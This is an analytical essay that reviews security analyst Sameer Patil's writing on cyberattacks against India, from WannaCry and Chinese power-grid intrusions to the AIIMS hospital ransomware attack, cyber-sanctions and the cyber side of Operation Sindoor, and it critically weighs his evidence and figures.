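# Sameer Patil on AI-enabled cyber threats and India's cybersecurity

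## Patil's early work and India's cyber defences, 2017 to 2022

Sameer Patil is an Indian security analyst who writes about cyberattacks on India and how the country should respond. Patil directs the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, from its Mumbai office. Patil previously worked at the National Security Council Secretariat, which serves the prime minister's main advisory body on security, and at Gateway House, a foreign-policy think tank. Patil also sits on the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Cybersecurity and the advisory board of the Global Partnership for Responsible Cyber Behaviour, a project of the British defence think tank RUSI.

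Patil has a doctorate in international politics from Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi. According to the author's note for Patil's book *Securing India in the Cyber Era* (2022), the job at the Secretariat covered counter-terrorism, regional security and Kashmir, and included the first rounds of intelligence dialogues with the United States and Britain after the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Patil's writing reflects this background. It usually treats a cyberattack as part of a dispute between states and discusses the software later. The technical detail is sometimes imprecise. Patil more than once calls Iran's Natanz plant a reactor, although it enriches uranium.

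India is a large target for cyberattacks. More than half of its 1.4 billion people were online by 2023, according to *Interpreting India's Cyber Statecraft*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Devanny and Laudrain, 2025). Many of them depend on two national systems, the Aadhaar digital identity and the Unified Payments Interface. India also has territorial disputes with Pakistan and China, the two states Patil most often names as sources of attacks.

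### Who defends Indian networks

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) has the widest remit. The government set it up in 2004, under what is now the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, to warn of cyber threats and coordinate the national response to incidents.

The National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC) has the narrower task of protecting the computer systems behind critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would harm the whole country, such as power grids, hospitals, banks and telecoms. Patil described its work in a 2021 Hindustan Times article, *Cyber attacks on critical infrastructure*. The centre writes detailed technical guidelines for the operators of these systems and sends them reports on known vulnerabilities. Separate response teams for thermal power, hydropower and transmission pass on information about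 incidents in the electricity sector.

The National Cyber Security Coordinator, a post dating from 2015 within the National Security Council Secretariat, stands above both. The Coordinator advises the government on policy, works closely with CERT-In and oversees NCIIPC, along with a coordination centre that gathers and shares information about current threats. The army, navy and air force share the Defence Cyber Agency, formed in 2019 (Devanny and Laudrain give 2018), which protects military networks and conducts military cyber operations. Two intelligence agencies, the National Technical Research Organisation (NTRO) and the Research and Analysis Wing, are responsible for spying and sabotage abroad.

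NCIIPC answers to the Coordinator but is formally a unit of NTRO. Patil criticised this arrangement in *India's vulnerable SCADA systems* (2014), written for The Pioneer and carried by Gateway House. He argued that being inside a secretive intelligence agency makes the centre almost invisible to the public and therefore less effective. His argument has some force because NCIIPC depends on private companies to tell it about their weaknesses.

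The policy behind these institutions is the National Cyber Security Policy of 2013. Devanny and Laudrain list its main aims as safeguarding critical information infrastructure, reducing the vulnerability of information technology, promoting public-private partnerships and international cooperation, and spreading awareness. SPRF's *Is India Ready for the Next Wave of Digital Threats?* faults it for offering general guidelines without enforceable standards. Patil had noted in 2014 that the policy did not mention industrial control systems, the computers that run pipelines, dams and steel plants. Indian operators had installed many of these systems before the internet reached them. In 2023 NCIIPC produced a reference framework that sets out responsibilities for seven critical sectors. By Patil's account, a full successor to the policy, the National Cyber Security Strategy, has been in preparation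 since 2020 and was still unreleased in May 2026.

### WannaCry

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data, and often steals it, so that the attacker can demand payment. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 12 May 2017 led Britain's National Health Service to cancel 13,500 outpatient appointments. Wheeler and Alderdice, in *Cyber Collateral*, blame North Korea for the attack and put its total cost at up to $4 billion.

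Patil responded to WannaCry within five days. *Ransomware attack: keeping cyberspace safe*, which Gateway House published on 17 May, argued that critical infrastructure, such as healthcare and financial services, is ransomware's favourite target, and that states must unite to respond. The first claim is plausible, since a hospital that cannot open its records has a strong reason to pay quickly. WannaCry is weak evidence for it, however. The program spread on its own to any Windows machine that lacked a particular security update, and hospitals suffered because they ran many such machines. The Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021, in which a criminal group disrupted a pipeline carrying about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, fits Patil's description better. Patil and Tobias Scholz renewed the call for joint action in *Harnessing the G20's Potential for Global Counter-Ransomware Efforts*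 (2023).

It is still unclear how badly WannaCry hit India. The technology minister said at the time that there was no major impact, and CERT-In told reporters it had five formal reports of incidents, according to Firstpost. Later that year, P.C. Haldar, a former director of the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, put the official count at around 45,000 computers and the true one at perhaps 250,000, The Hindu (2017) reported. Haldar declined to explain the higher figure. CERT-In's number is lower than Haldar's partly because one report can cover a whole network. The rest of the gap may exist because victims keep quiet about attacks, as Haldar complained.

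Patil made the same complaint in 2014 and 2021, in much the same words. Companies fear that admitting a weakness will expose them and help their rivals, so each one patches its own systems after an attack and says little. Officials object that this short-term response ignores the possibility of a concerted campaign against the whole country. Patil proposes a public-private partnership with common security standards, strict audits and a framework for reporting incidents. Patil was still proposing this seven years later, which suggests that little had changed. Neither article addresses the harder question of what would make a company report an attack when it is better off staying silent.

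### *Securing India in the Cyber Era*

Patil's book, which Routledge published in 2022 in a Gateway House series, brings these concerns together in fewer than 100 pages. Its six chapters cover the geopolitics of cyberspace, India's vulnerabilities and responses, critical infrastructure, digital payments, the dark web and cyber diplomacy.

Patil argues in the opening chapter of *Securing India in the Cyber Era* that states now carry on their existing rivalries through computer networks. This is easy because there are no agreed rules for state behaviour and attribution is hard. Attribution means establishing, and sometimes publicly stating, who carried out a cyberattack. Attackers route their traffic through servers in several countries, so investigators can rarely trace an attack straight back to them. Patil credits the United States with real progress in identifying individual hackers and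 groups, but finds that proving a government's involvement remains difficult.

Patil supports this with a table of major incidents since the 2007 attack on Estonia's websites. Many are linked to political conflicts, such as the disabling of Georgian government sites during the 2008 war with Russia. Others look like ordinary theft. A criminal gang called Carbanak took at least $300 million from more than 100 banks, and hackers emptied the Mt. Gox bitcoin exchange. Geopolitics explains the political attacks well but hardly explains the thefts, which call for policing rather than the diplomacy and deterrence suited to political attacks.

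Before 2020, the cyber incidents affecting India's critical infrastructure were near misses. Stuxnet, a program the United States and Israel allegedly built to damage Iran's nuclear programme, also infected computers in India but caused no significant disruption there. In the Hindustan Times, Patil put the number of infected computers at between 10,000 and 80,000. In September 2019, malware got into the administrative network of the Kudankulam nuclear power plant in Tamil Nadu. Patil took reports that the malware was custom-built as a sign of a deliberate attack.

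India's payment systems had already suffered a worse attack in August 2018, when hackers broke into Cosmos Bank, one of the country's oldest cooperative banks, and took over the server that approves cash-machine withdrawals. They then withdrew money in 28 countries and sent fraudulent transfers through SWIFT, the international bank messaging network. Devanny and Laudrain put the loss at about $13.5 million and attribute the attack to the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to the North Korean state. The case also makes it harder to separate state rivalry from theft, since a state-linked group was stealing for money.

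The most detailed recommendations concern the dark web, the part of the internet that users reach through anonymising software. Gateway House published a passage from this chapter in January 2022. Patil sees a shortage of forensic skills as the main gap in Indian policing and calls for dedicated police units, closer work with foreign agencies, and cooperation with cryptocurrency exchanges and virtual private network providers. But Patil's own evidence on foreign crackdowns is discouraging. After the FBI closed the Silk Road drug market in 2013, a replacement soon appeared. In a United Nations study of people who had bought drugs on sites that later closed, more than half said the closures had not affected them, and only 9% had stopped buying on the dark web altogether. Patil calls such crackdowns temporary setbacks but still recommends more capacity for them. This recommendation is defensible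 if the aim is to catch particular sellers, but much less so if the aim is to shrink the trade.

Ghosh (2022), reviewing the book for the Indian journal *Strategic Analysis*, shares its premise that cyberspace has become the most prominent arena for geopolitical contest, and describes online criminal gangs as working "mostly with state patronage". Patil is more careful, at least in the Colonial Pipeline case, noting that US officials blamed a Russia-based gang but had so far ruled out a role for the Russian government.

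### Sanctions as an answer to cyberattacks

In an ORF paper of September 2022, *Assessing the Efficacy of the West's Autonomous Cyber-Sanctions Regime*, Patil examined cyber-sanctions as a possible way to punish states for using hackers against each other, which they usually do with impunity. He defines them as economic sanctions and trade restrictions that states impose on their own authority, outside the United Nations, to deter and punish malicious cyber activity. A government names the people or organisations it holds responsible, then freezes their assets, bars them from travel or forbids its own companies to deal with them.

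The United States first used sanctions against a specific cyberattack in January 2015, after hackers backed by North Korea broke into Sony Pictures. It named three North Korean entities and ten individuals. A presidential order that April created a standing programme, and a later change added interference in elections. Patil cites a count by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of 311 US cyber-related sanctions between 2012 and 2021:

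| Target | Number |
|---|---|
| Russia | 141 |
| Iran | 112 |
| North Korea | 18 |
| Others | 40 |

The European Union adopted its own system in 2019 and first used it in July 2020, against six people and three entities, over WannaCry and several other attacks. Britain and Australia later adopted their own systems.

Patil finds that all this has had little deterrent effect. Attacks on American networks continued after the sanctions on Russian intelligence officers, and North Korea widened its targets to include cryptocurrency exchanges and investment firms. Patil argues that governments persist when an attack serves their interests. Sanctions may even worsen the problem in North Korea's case, because the country robs banks partly to replace money that UN sanctions have cut off.

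Patil writes that US measures "only generated additional cyberattacks", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Attacks followed the sanctions, but this does not show that the sanctions caused them, and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been otherwise. There is good evidence for the narrower finding that sanctions did not stop the states they targeted.

In Patil's view, sanctions also caused Russian technology companies to lose clients and partners, and publicised the ties between the Lazarus Group and the North Korean state. The first effect depended on the West's lead in technology supply chains and its influence over global finance. India relies on Chinese imports and has no comparable leverage over China, so the effect that looks most like a success for the West would be the hardest for India to copy.

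Patil nonetheless thinks India should consider sanctions. The number of incidents that CERT-In handled rose from 53,081 in 2017 to 1,402,809 in 2021, although part of the increase may reflect better detection and fuller reporting. Patil places sanctions within a scheme by the American political scientist Joseph Nye, who lists four ways to discourage cyberattacks. Sanctions fall mainly under the first, deterrence by punishment, in which a state threatens to penalise attackers. A state can also make attacks unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial), rely on economic ties that would make an attack hurt the attacker too, or rely on shared norms against certain acts.

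The legal reasoning is the weakest part of the paper. Patil notes that international law permits force in self-defence only against an "armed attack", and that no cyberattack on India had reached that threshold. Patil then suggests sanctions under the same right of self-defence, which does not apply if the threshold has not been met. The law of countermeasures would be a better basis, since it allows a state to answer an unlawful act with proportionate steps short of force. Many sanctions need no such justification, because states are generally free to refuse trade or entry unless a treaty requires them to allow it.

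The political case for cyber-sanctions is stronger. India has never supported sanctions outside the UN, but it had already begun to use similar measures. It withdrew Pakistan's most-favoured-nation trade status after a terrorist attack in Kashmir in February 2019. In April 2020 it restricted investment from countries that share a land border with India, a step aimed mainly at China. After the deadly border clash with China that June, it banned Chinese apps, and it later kept Chinese companies out of its 5G trials. Patil presents cyber-sanctions as a more formal version of the same policy.

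Patil endorses sanctions, but with conditions. India would first have to decide whether they are meant to change an adversary's behaviour, deny it access to Indian markets and technology, or send a signal. It would also need a law and an office to enforce them, modelled on the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. Patil suggests that the National Cyber Security Coordinator start the discussion between agencies. Sanctions would have to be selective and used alongside stronger defences and offensive operations. Patil lists deterrence first among the merits of sanctions, but the Western measures deterred little, so signalling looks like the most realistic of the three purposes.

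Attribution is the hardest condition to meet. It takes technical evidence, legal scrutiny and political will, and publishing the evidence can expose the secret methods used to gather it. By Patil's count, Indian officials had publicly pointed to China only twice. In 2010 the national security adviser spoke of Chinese attempts to hack the prime minister's office, and in 2020 a state minister hinted that Chinese malware had played a part in a Mumbai power cut. Patil wants India to start setting out technical evidence, with help from private security firms, and to coordinate its accusations with other countries that China has targeted, including Vietnam, Singapore and Taiwan as well as Western partners. These partners would share the diplomatic consequences. But India has active border disputes with both states it would be accusing, and Patil leaves open whether the government would think attribution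 worth the consequences.

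## Power grids, hospitals and ransomware, 2020 to 2023

Private security firms supply much of the technical evidence that Patil wants India to use when it accuses other states. For the attacks on India's power grid, Patil relies on one American company, Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about hackers to businesses and governments.

### The power-grid intrusions

Mumbai lost power on 12 October 2020, five months after Indian and Chinese troops began clashing on their disputed border. Maharashtra's energy minister suspected sabotage, and the state's home minister later cited a preliminary police report to support that suspicion, according to Firstpost's *How China-linked group RedEcho is targeting India's power grid*. The national power minister, R.K. Singh, instead suggested human error.

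The following February, Recorded Future's *China-Linked Group RedEcho Targets the Indian Power Sector Amid Heightened Border Tensions* (2021) described a much wider campaign. At least five Chinese groups were using ShadowPad, a backdoor that gives an intruder lasting remote access. The company's analysts identified servers that controlled ShadowPad and looked for Indian computers in regular contact with them. They traced 21 internet addresses to ten power-sector organisations and also found two seaports among the targets. The suspected victims included four of India's five Regional Load Despatch Centres, which balance electricity supply and demand across the grid. This method detects contact with a hostile server well, but it reveals much less about what the intruders did once inside.

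Recorded Future had too little evidence to blame a known Chinese group, so it named the intruders RedEcho. Control centres hold few commercial secrets, and the company inferred that RedEcho wanted a foothold for later use. China might use such access to send a signal during a crisis, support influence operations or prepare for military escalation. The company called the alleged link between malware and the Mumbai power cut "unsubstantiated". TechTarget's *Chinese threat group 'RedEcho' targeting Indian power grid* reported that the company had no evidence that RedEcho had caused any blackout.

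In a second report, *Continued Targeting of Indian Power Grid Assets by Chinese State-Sponsored Activity Group* (April 2022), Recorded Future said that since at least September 2021 intruders had probably broken into seven or more State Load Despatch Centres, which do similar work for individual states. All the centres identified were in northern India, near the disputed border in Ladakh. The intruders had also compromised a national emergency response system and the Indian subsidiary of a logistics company. They ran ShadowPad through security cameras and video recorders, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, that they had probably hijacked. RedEcho had targeted one of the state centres before, but nearly all the other victims were new and the attackers had set up their servers differently. Recorded Future found no technical evidence that this was RedEcho and gave the group a temporary label,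 TAG-38.

Patil (2023) does not distinguish RedEcho from TAG-38. *Cybersecurity Threats to Regional Stability in the Asia-Pacific*, a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network in Seoul, dates the intrusions to October 2020 and April 2022 and cites only the RedEcho report for both, although that report came out months before the TAG-38 intrusions began. Distinguishing the groups would have helped Patil's argument, because two separate groups pursuing the same unusual kind of target would look more like a state priority than the habit of one team.

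Indian officials played down the 2022 intrusions. According to The Week's *After Ladakh cyber attack India needs to prepare for future threats* (2022), the foreign ministry's spokesperson said that India had systems to protect its critical infrastructure, and had no information that India had raised the matter with China. Singh acknowledged Chinese attempts but described India's defences as strong. OODA Loop reported that he confirmed at least two attempts on centres near Ladakh, both unsuccessful. China denied involvement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of the Indian power grid* (2022). Five months after Singh's remarks, Patil counted two occasions on which Indian officials had pointed to China. Singh's remarks appear to be a third.

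The official account and Recorded Future's findings can both be true if the hackers entered office networks but never reached the equipment that runs the grid. In 2022, the company saw no evidence that hackers had accessed industrial control systems, though it could not rule this out. Nobody has shown that either campaign caused an outage.

### Nuclear plants and the "air gap"

Patil (2023) cites the grid intrusions again in *Twenty-five years of Pokhran*, an article for the 25th anniversary of India's 1998 nuclear tests. He writes that "Chinese military-linked hackers" had breached the seven state centres, and gives this as an example of attacks on SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems, which operators use to run power grids and reactors. Recorded Future's report supports neither the military link nor the SCADA example. Groups linked to China's civilian intelligence ministry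 use the ShadowPad malware, as do groups linked to its army, and the company had seen no access to control systems.

Patil's general concern about these systems, which dates back to 2014, is sound. Operators have connected many of the older ones to the internet for remote working, often without fixing known flaws. Officials reply that nuclear plants are "air-gapped", meaning their critical computers have no connection to other networks. Patil calls this protection a myth, because someone can carry malware across the gap on a USB stick, as happened with Stuxnet in Iran. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Lessons from the cyberattack on India's largest nuclear power plant* (2019) had made the same objection soon after the Kudankulam breach, and counted more than 20 known cyber incidents at nuclear facilities since 1990.

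Investigators found that the malware at Kudankulam had targeted a single computer on the administrative network, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cyberattack Hits Indian Nuclear Plant*. The plant's operator said the reactor controls were entirely separate, so the breach is not an example of a failed air gap. Patil thinks later safeguards, including a device that blocks unauthorised programs, have prevented a repeat. This is hard to verify, since by his own account officials first denied the breach and then admitted it.

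### The attack on AIIMS

The best-known Indian case of these years was a cyberattack on the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in Delhi, the country's leading public hospital. The attack led the hospital to shut down its servers on 23 November 2022. It crippled the information system that holds laboratory reports and health records from the hospital's departments, according to ThePrint's *Why aren't we taking it more seriously?*. On 29 November the hospital announced that it had restored the data, but staff were still working by hand while technicians cleaned the systems. Gulshan Rai, a former head of CERT-In, called it the most serious attack he had witnessed on an Indian institution.

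Whether the attackers asked for money is still disputed. A news report claimed that they had demanded 200 crore rupees (2 billion rupees, or about $24 million), which the Delhi Police denied. Sunny Nehra, a security researcher, cited confidential contacts in the investigation when he told ThePrint that the program was ransomware that also encrypted backup copies. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's answer to parliament a month later, *Cyber Attack in AIIMS* (2022), does not mention a demand. But it lists section 385 of the Indian Penal Code, which concerns extortion, among the provisions under which police had opened a case. This makes a demand more plausible but does not prove there was one.

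The ministry said the attackers compromised five servers because AIIMS had not properly divided its network into segments, which would have kept an intruder in one part from easily reaching the rest. Members of parliament had also asked how many patients' data the hackers had stolen. The minister gave no number, although press reports had raised fears for the records of 30 to 40 million people.

Patil's October 2023 brief lists the ransomware attack on the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) among "prominent examples attributed to China" and Chinese state-sponsored groups. His only source for this is a Hindustan Times story of 14 December 2022, whose headline cites a "report" that the attack originated from China. One week later, the government told parliament that "unknown threat actors" were responsible.

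Even if the traffic did come from China, that would not show who sent it, as Patil had warned in the paper on sanctions. Other evidence suggests ordinary crime. Nehra compared the program to LockBit 3.0, and Patil's brief, in discussing an attack on the Japanese port of Nagoya, describes the LockBit gang as based in Russia. This evidence is also weak, because the comparison rests on anonymous contacts and similar software does not prove a common author. The Free Press Journal's *The deadly cyber Line of Actual Control* leaves open whether the attackers were Chinese or criminals seeking a ransom. That is the right position on the public evidence, and Patil's list should not include AIIMS without a warning to the reader.

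AIIMS faced another malware attack in June 2023, but this time its security systems stopped it, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Mounting Cyber Espionage and Hacking Threat from China* (2023).

### Patil on China and Pakistan

Patil describes China's cyberattacks as "grey-zone tactics", actions between peace and war that help a state reach its goals without setting off a full conflict. He writes that China uses them against countries with which it has territorial disputes, and that its activity against India intensified after the border standoff began in May 2020. He compares the Indian cases with attacks on Taiwanese websites during Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022 and with spying on Vietnam's government and military. He sees them as "a combination of Chinese coercion and retribution".

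Other analysts agree about the timing. In the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *China-India Brief #230* (2023), Neeraj Singh Manhas cites Indian police officials who counted more than 40,300 attempted attacks in five days of June 2020, mostly from the Chinese city of Chengdu. *Cyber Deterrence in the Indian Context* (2026), by Sameer Dasaka of Recorded Future, also places India in a cyber "grey zone" between China and Pakistan. Dasaka's agreement adds little independent support because Patil's account already depends on Recorded Future's research.

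However, the border standoff cannot explain all of this activity. Recorded Future found RedEcho using a web address that imitated that of NTPC, a large Indian power company. Someone had registered the address in July 2019, so some of the preparation probably came before the standoff. The TAG-38 intrusions began after both armies had partly withdrawn in February 2021. Recorded Future concluded that the grid was probably a long-term priority for some Chinese state-sponsored hackers, which suggests they would have been interested in it even with a quieter border.

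It is also doubtful that the grid intrusions were meant as coercion. To coerce India, China would have to let India know about the threat and how to end it. These intruders hid, and RedEcho abandoned its servers once Recorded Future had exposed them. This looks more like spying or preparation for a future conflict. Manhas considers three possible motives: retaliation for the border clash, intelligence gathering, and a longer effort to hold back India's development. The public evidence does not settle which is right.

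Recorded Future observed Sidewinder, a suspected Indian state-sponsored group, targeting Chinese military and government bodies in 2020. Patil's brief mentions only a "gradual uptick" in India's cyberwarfare capabilities. If the two states hack each other, some Chinese activity may be a response to India's, a possibility Patil does not consider.

The evidence is even weaker for Patil's claim about Pakistan. *Pakistan is India's new cybersecurity headache* (Gateway House, 2021), by Patil and the economist Aditya Bhan, describes a real improvement in Pakistani hacking. Earlier hackers mostly vandalised Indian websites, but in 2021 a program of Pakistani origin, ReverseRat 2.0, reached Indian officials through a forged invitation to a United Nations meeting. It could take pictures through a victim's webcam and copy files from USB devices.

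Patil and Bhan then call Pakistan China's "client state". They point to Pakistani propaganda during the standoff in Ladakh, an optical fibre link between Pakistan and China, and suspicions that the two countries' hackers cooperate. But they concede there is "no material evidence" that Pakistan produced the propaganda at China's behest. Three months later, Patil wrote a commentary that the Observer Research Foundation lists as *Pakistan emerges as China's proxy against India*.

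Pakistan has its own reasons to spy on India, so its hackers need not be acting as a proxy. Patil and Bhan themselves date the Pakistani group APT36 to 2016, well before the standoff. The proxy claim was not much firmer by May 2025, when an expert told The Week that a Chinese group "allegedly" backed a Pakistan-linked one (*How to make sure India's critical installations are not vulnerable to digital attacks*, 2025). Patil's 2023 brief does not repeat the claim. It names China, North Korea, Iran and Russia as the region's formidable attackers and mentions Pakistan only among several other states with significant capabilities.

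### Ransomware and the G20

The AIIMS hospital was poorly defended and could not easily do without its computers, whoever attacked it. Scholz and Patil's May 2023 brief on ransomware focuses on such organisations. They wrote it during India's G20 presidency for the T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20 group of large economies.

They argue that criminals favour organisations such as power grids, energy companies and smaller businesses, which concentrate on keeping services running and often neglect their defences because they hold little valuable data. These organisations also lose heavily from any interruption, so they tend to pay the ransom. This explanation fits a pipeline or a power company well, but it fits hospitals and banks less well because their data is extremely valuable. The brief still counts both among ransomware's favourite targets, as Patil had after WannaCry.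 The need to keep working explains all of these targets better than a lack of valuable data does.

Quick payments then finance more attacks. In an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service, developers lease ransomware and the servers that control it to other criminals, who carry out the attacks. The package can include tools for stealing data and publishing it if the victim refuses to pay. Attackers therefore don't need the skill to write the software themselves, and each ransom makes the business more attractive. Scholz and Patil cite the operator of Colonial Pipeline, which paid about $5 million, and mention in passing that AI chatbots have made advanced ransomware easier to develop. Another of their examples, NotPetya, does not fit this pattern because it only looked like ransomware, and victims who paid could not recover their files.

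Their main figures come from a survey by Sophos, a company that sells security software:

| Survey result | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations hit by ransomware | 37% | 66% |
| Paid $1 million or more | 4% | 11% |
| Paid less than $10,000 | 34% | 21% |

The brief presents the $1 million payments as a share of all organisations surveyed, but the percentages must describe only those that paid. In 2020 the two payment groups add up to 38%, more than the 37% of organisations that were hit. The percentages still show ransoms getting larger, but not that one in nine of the organisations surveyed paid $1 million. Sophos also found that 90% of organisations hit had trouble operating. Scholz and Patil think such figures may be too low, because many companies pay quietly to avoid bad publicity.

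They make four recommendations to the G20:

1. Build on existing efforts against ransomware, for instance by turning Japan's practices for protecting critical infrastructure into training or mutual assistance for other members.
2. Agree norms for state behaviour that cover ransomware explicitly, including a pledge that no member will let its territory serve as a base for ransomware campaigns.
3. Use the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, to bring national emergency response teams together and support a shared "Ransomware Resilience Repository".
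4. Support a United Nations treaty on cybercrime.

The UN General Assembly adopted a cybercrime treaty in December 2024. Of the other measures, the pledge would be the most valuable if governments kept it, because ransomware gangs depend on countries that tolerate them. But Russia belongs to the G20, and Scholz and Patil warn that states may outsource attacks to criminal gangs. A government that finds a gang useful could sign the pledge and deny knowing about the gang.

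None of the four recommendations deals directly with ransom payments, even though the brief treats them as what keeps the ransomware trade going. Governments could require victims to report payments or forbid some organisations to pay, but Scholz and Patil do not discuss these options. A ban would be risky for hospitals that cannot treat patients without their records, and these are the victims the brief is most concerned about.

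### Proposals for the Asia-Pacific

In his October 2023 brief, Patil turns from the G20 to a single region and makes four proposals. Governments should work towards a common position on state behaviour in cyberspace, including attribution, violations of sovereignty and the right of self-defence. They should investigate dark-web markets together, building on Interpol's work and on the measures Patil's book proposed for India. They should test their critical infrastructure with realistic attack simulations and keep a shared collection of malware for study. India, Japan, Indonesia and Australia should lead in creating a regional cybersecurity agency that would work with national response teams and industry experts.

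The simulations are the easiest to carry out because each government can run them alone. India's CERT-In already runs similar exercises. It had held 74 mock drills with 990 organisations by December 2022, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Patil does not mention these drills or explain what his simulations would add. A useful addition would be a test of whether an intruder on an office computer can reach critical servers, which was the weakness at AIIMS.

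A common position on state behaviour would be much harder to reach. Patil notes that Japan, South Korea and Australia largely follow the United States on cyber policy, while Myanmar, Thailand and Cambodia have moved closer to China. India aligns with neither. In their Carnegie Endowment study, Devanny and Laudrain find that India approaches the subject through its concern for territorial integrity and sovereignty. It may therefore be reluctant to accept common rules on attribution that limit its freedom to decide when to accuse a neighbour.

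The regional agency faces the same divisions, and Patil does not say whether China would be a member. If China joined, the other members would be sharing details of attacks with the state they most often suspect. If it did not, governments close to China might stay out, and the agency would look like an extension of the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States), which already has a cybersecurity partnership. According to ISAS (2025), a brief from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, India now treats cyber issues largely as national security issues, which affects its diplomacy. That makes officials less willing to reveal what they know.

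Another reason for doubt is Patil's own finding, in the sanctions paper, that European Union members struggle to share classified information about cyberattacks because their laws, capabilities and views of the threat differ. He cites an expert who says that such sharing happens by accident or when one agency takes the initiative. The Asia-Pacific lacks the EU's common institutions and decades of practice. The shared malware collection is a more realistic place to start, since national response teams could exchange samples without revealing which organisation was attacked or whom they suspect.

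## Operation Sindoor and Patil's case for cyber deterrence, 2025 to 2026

The intrusions of 2020 to 2023 took place in peacetime, although the border with China was tense. In May 2025 India had to defend its networks while fighting Pakistan. In *Operation Sindoor at One*, Patil (2026) concludes that the defences held but that India did too little to deter its attackers. It used its own hackers only to retaliate, rarely names those who attack it, and still has no national strategy covering civilian systems.

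### The attacks of April and May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. *Digital War* (Samuel and Sharma, 2025), a brief for a New Delhi defence think tank, describes the cyberattacks of the following days. Hackers defaced the websites of army schools and Rajasthan's education department, and tried to break into an army housing database and an air force job-placement portal. APT36, the Pakistani group that Patil and Bhan had described in 2021, targeted Indian officials with malware hidden in documents about the Pahalgam attack.

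On the night of 6 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it linked to terrorism. Pakistan responded with drones and missiles, and the two sides agreed to stop fighting on 10 May (Mann 2026, *54 govt sites, Telegram group and young minds*). According to Patil, the cyberattacks peaked when the strikes began. They included phishing, defacements and distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic from many computers until it stops responding. The attacks became less frequent after the ceasefire but did not end.

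Indian hackers meanwhile attacked Pakistani organisations, including the Defence Housing Authority, the Army Welfare Trust and the air force's Shaheen Foundation. Patil describes this as retaliation for the Pakistani barrage. ThaiCERT's *CERT-In Issues Urgent Warning as Hacktivists Launch Cyber Onslaught Against Indian Systems* (2025) cites the security firm NSFOCUS, which found that attacks on India rose by 500% in the days after Pahalgam and attacks on Pakistan by 700%. This suggests that hackers were targeting both countries from early in the crisis, so the order of events may have been less clear than Patil's account implies.

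Hacker groups exaggerated or invented many of the hacks they claimed. Samuel and Sharma list an unsubstantiated claim that hackers took 247 gigabytes of data from the National Informatics Centre, and a supposed breach of the Election Commission that reused data first leaked in 2023. The government's fact-checkers issued more than 60 corrections in five days, including one to a false story that Pakistan had hit 70% of India's power grid.

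Patil sees a "seamless integration" of hacking and propaganda by Pakistan. The two reinforced each other, but there is less evidence that the Pakistani state organised the whole campaign. Dozens of groups took part, several of them apparently from other countries, and they could have rallied around a shared hashtag without orders.

### What the figures count

Patil cites two totals from Maharashtra Cyber, the state police's cybercrime wing: 10 million "intrusions" and 1.5 million attacks, of which 150 succeeded. He does not explain why the totals differ so much.

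*Dissecting the Cyber Aspect of Operation Sindoor*, Lokendra Sharma's article for the magazine India's World, attributes the larger total to a report that the agency released on 10 May. The smaller total comes from a second report, which ThePrint described two days later in *Pakistan-allied hackers launched 15 lakh cyber attacks on Indian websites* (2025). The Week's *Maharashtra Cyber records over 10 lakh online attacks targeting India* (2025) includes a count that the agency gave before the strikes. Quick Heal's *Cyber hackers launched 650 attacks on Indian infrastructure between May 7–10* gives a much lower number, published by the security firm Seqrite.

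| Counted by | Made public in 2025 | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra Cyber | 1 May | Over 1 million | Attacks on Indian systems since Pahalgam |
| Maharashtra Cyber | 10 May | Over 10 million | "Intrusion attempts" recorded by monitoring systems |
| Maharashtra Cyber | 12 May | About 1.5 million | Attacks on infrastructure websites by seven named groups |
| Seqrite | May | Over 650 | Incidents between 7 and 10 May |

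A running total cannot fall from 10 million to 1.5 million in two days, so the agency must have been counting different things. Sharma points out that "intrusion attempt" is a very broad category. A single automated program can make thousands of attempts, and few attempts succeed. The 1.5 million covers only the attacks that the agency attributed to seven groups, and may be part of the 10 million. Patil writes "intrusions" where the agency counted attempts, which makes the larger figure sound like 10 million break-ins.

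If 150 of 1.5 million attacks succeeded, the success rate was 0.01%, but the total number of attacks is uncertain. The Week's *Cyber attacks on India continue even after understanding with Pak Cyber officials* (2025), a news-agency story from the same day as ThePrint's, also reports 150 successes but gives the total as 1.5 crore (15 million) instead of 15 lakh (1.5 million), which would make the rate 0.001%. Someone probably confused the two Indian units.

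A more serious problem is that the success rate per attempt is a poor measure of damage. If an attacker doubles the number of automated attempts without any more successes, the rate halves but the victim is no safer. The rate also counts every success equally. The known successes in 2025 included defacements of a town council's website near Mumbai and a military nursing college's site in Jalandhar. The 2022 intrusion at the AIIMS hospital did far more harm than either. Successful spies also try to avoid detection, so the count may miss them. Hours of service downtime, the number of records stolen and the time taken to find intruders would be better measures.

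Seqrite's figure is easier to interpret because it counts incidents, such as phishing campaigns, malware infections and data leaks. It is still not directly comparable with Maharashtra Cyber's 150 successful attacks, because it combines defacements and leaks, which are successful by definition, with phishing messages, which may fail. Seqrite also belongs to Quick Heal, which sells security software and has a commercial interest in the threat looking large.

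Seqrite dates the start of the campaign to 17 April, five days before the Pahalgam attack. Some of the hacking that analysts now associate with Operation Sindoor may therefore have been routine spying already under way.

### How deterrence fared

Patil uses the four-part scheme from his 2022 paper on sanctions: denial, punishment, entanglement (mutual dependence) and shared norms. He adds that deterrence needs capability, communication and credibility. A state must be able to carry out its threat, and its adversary must know what would trigger it and believe that the state would follow through.

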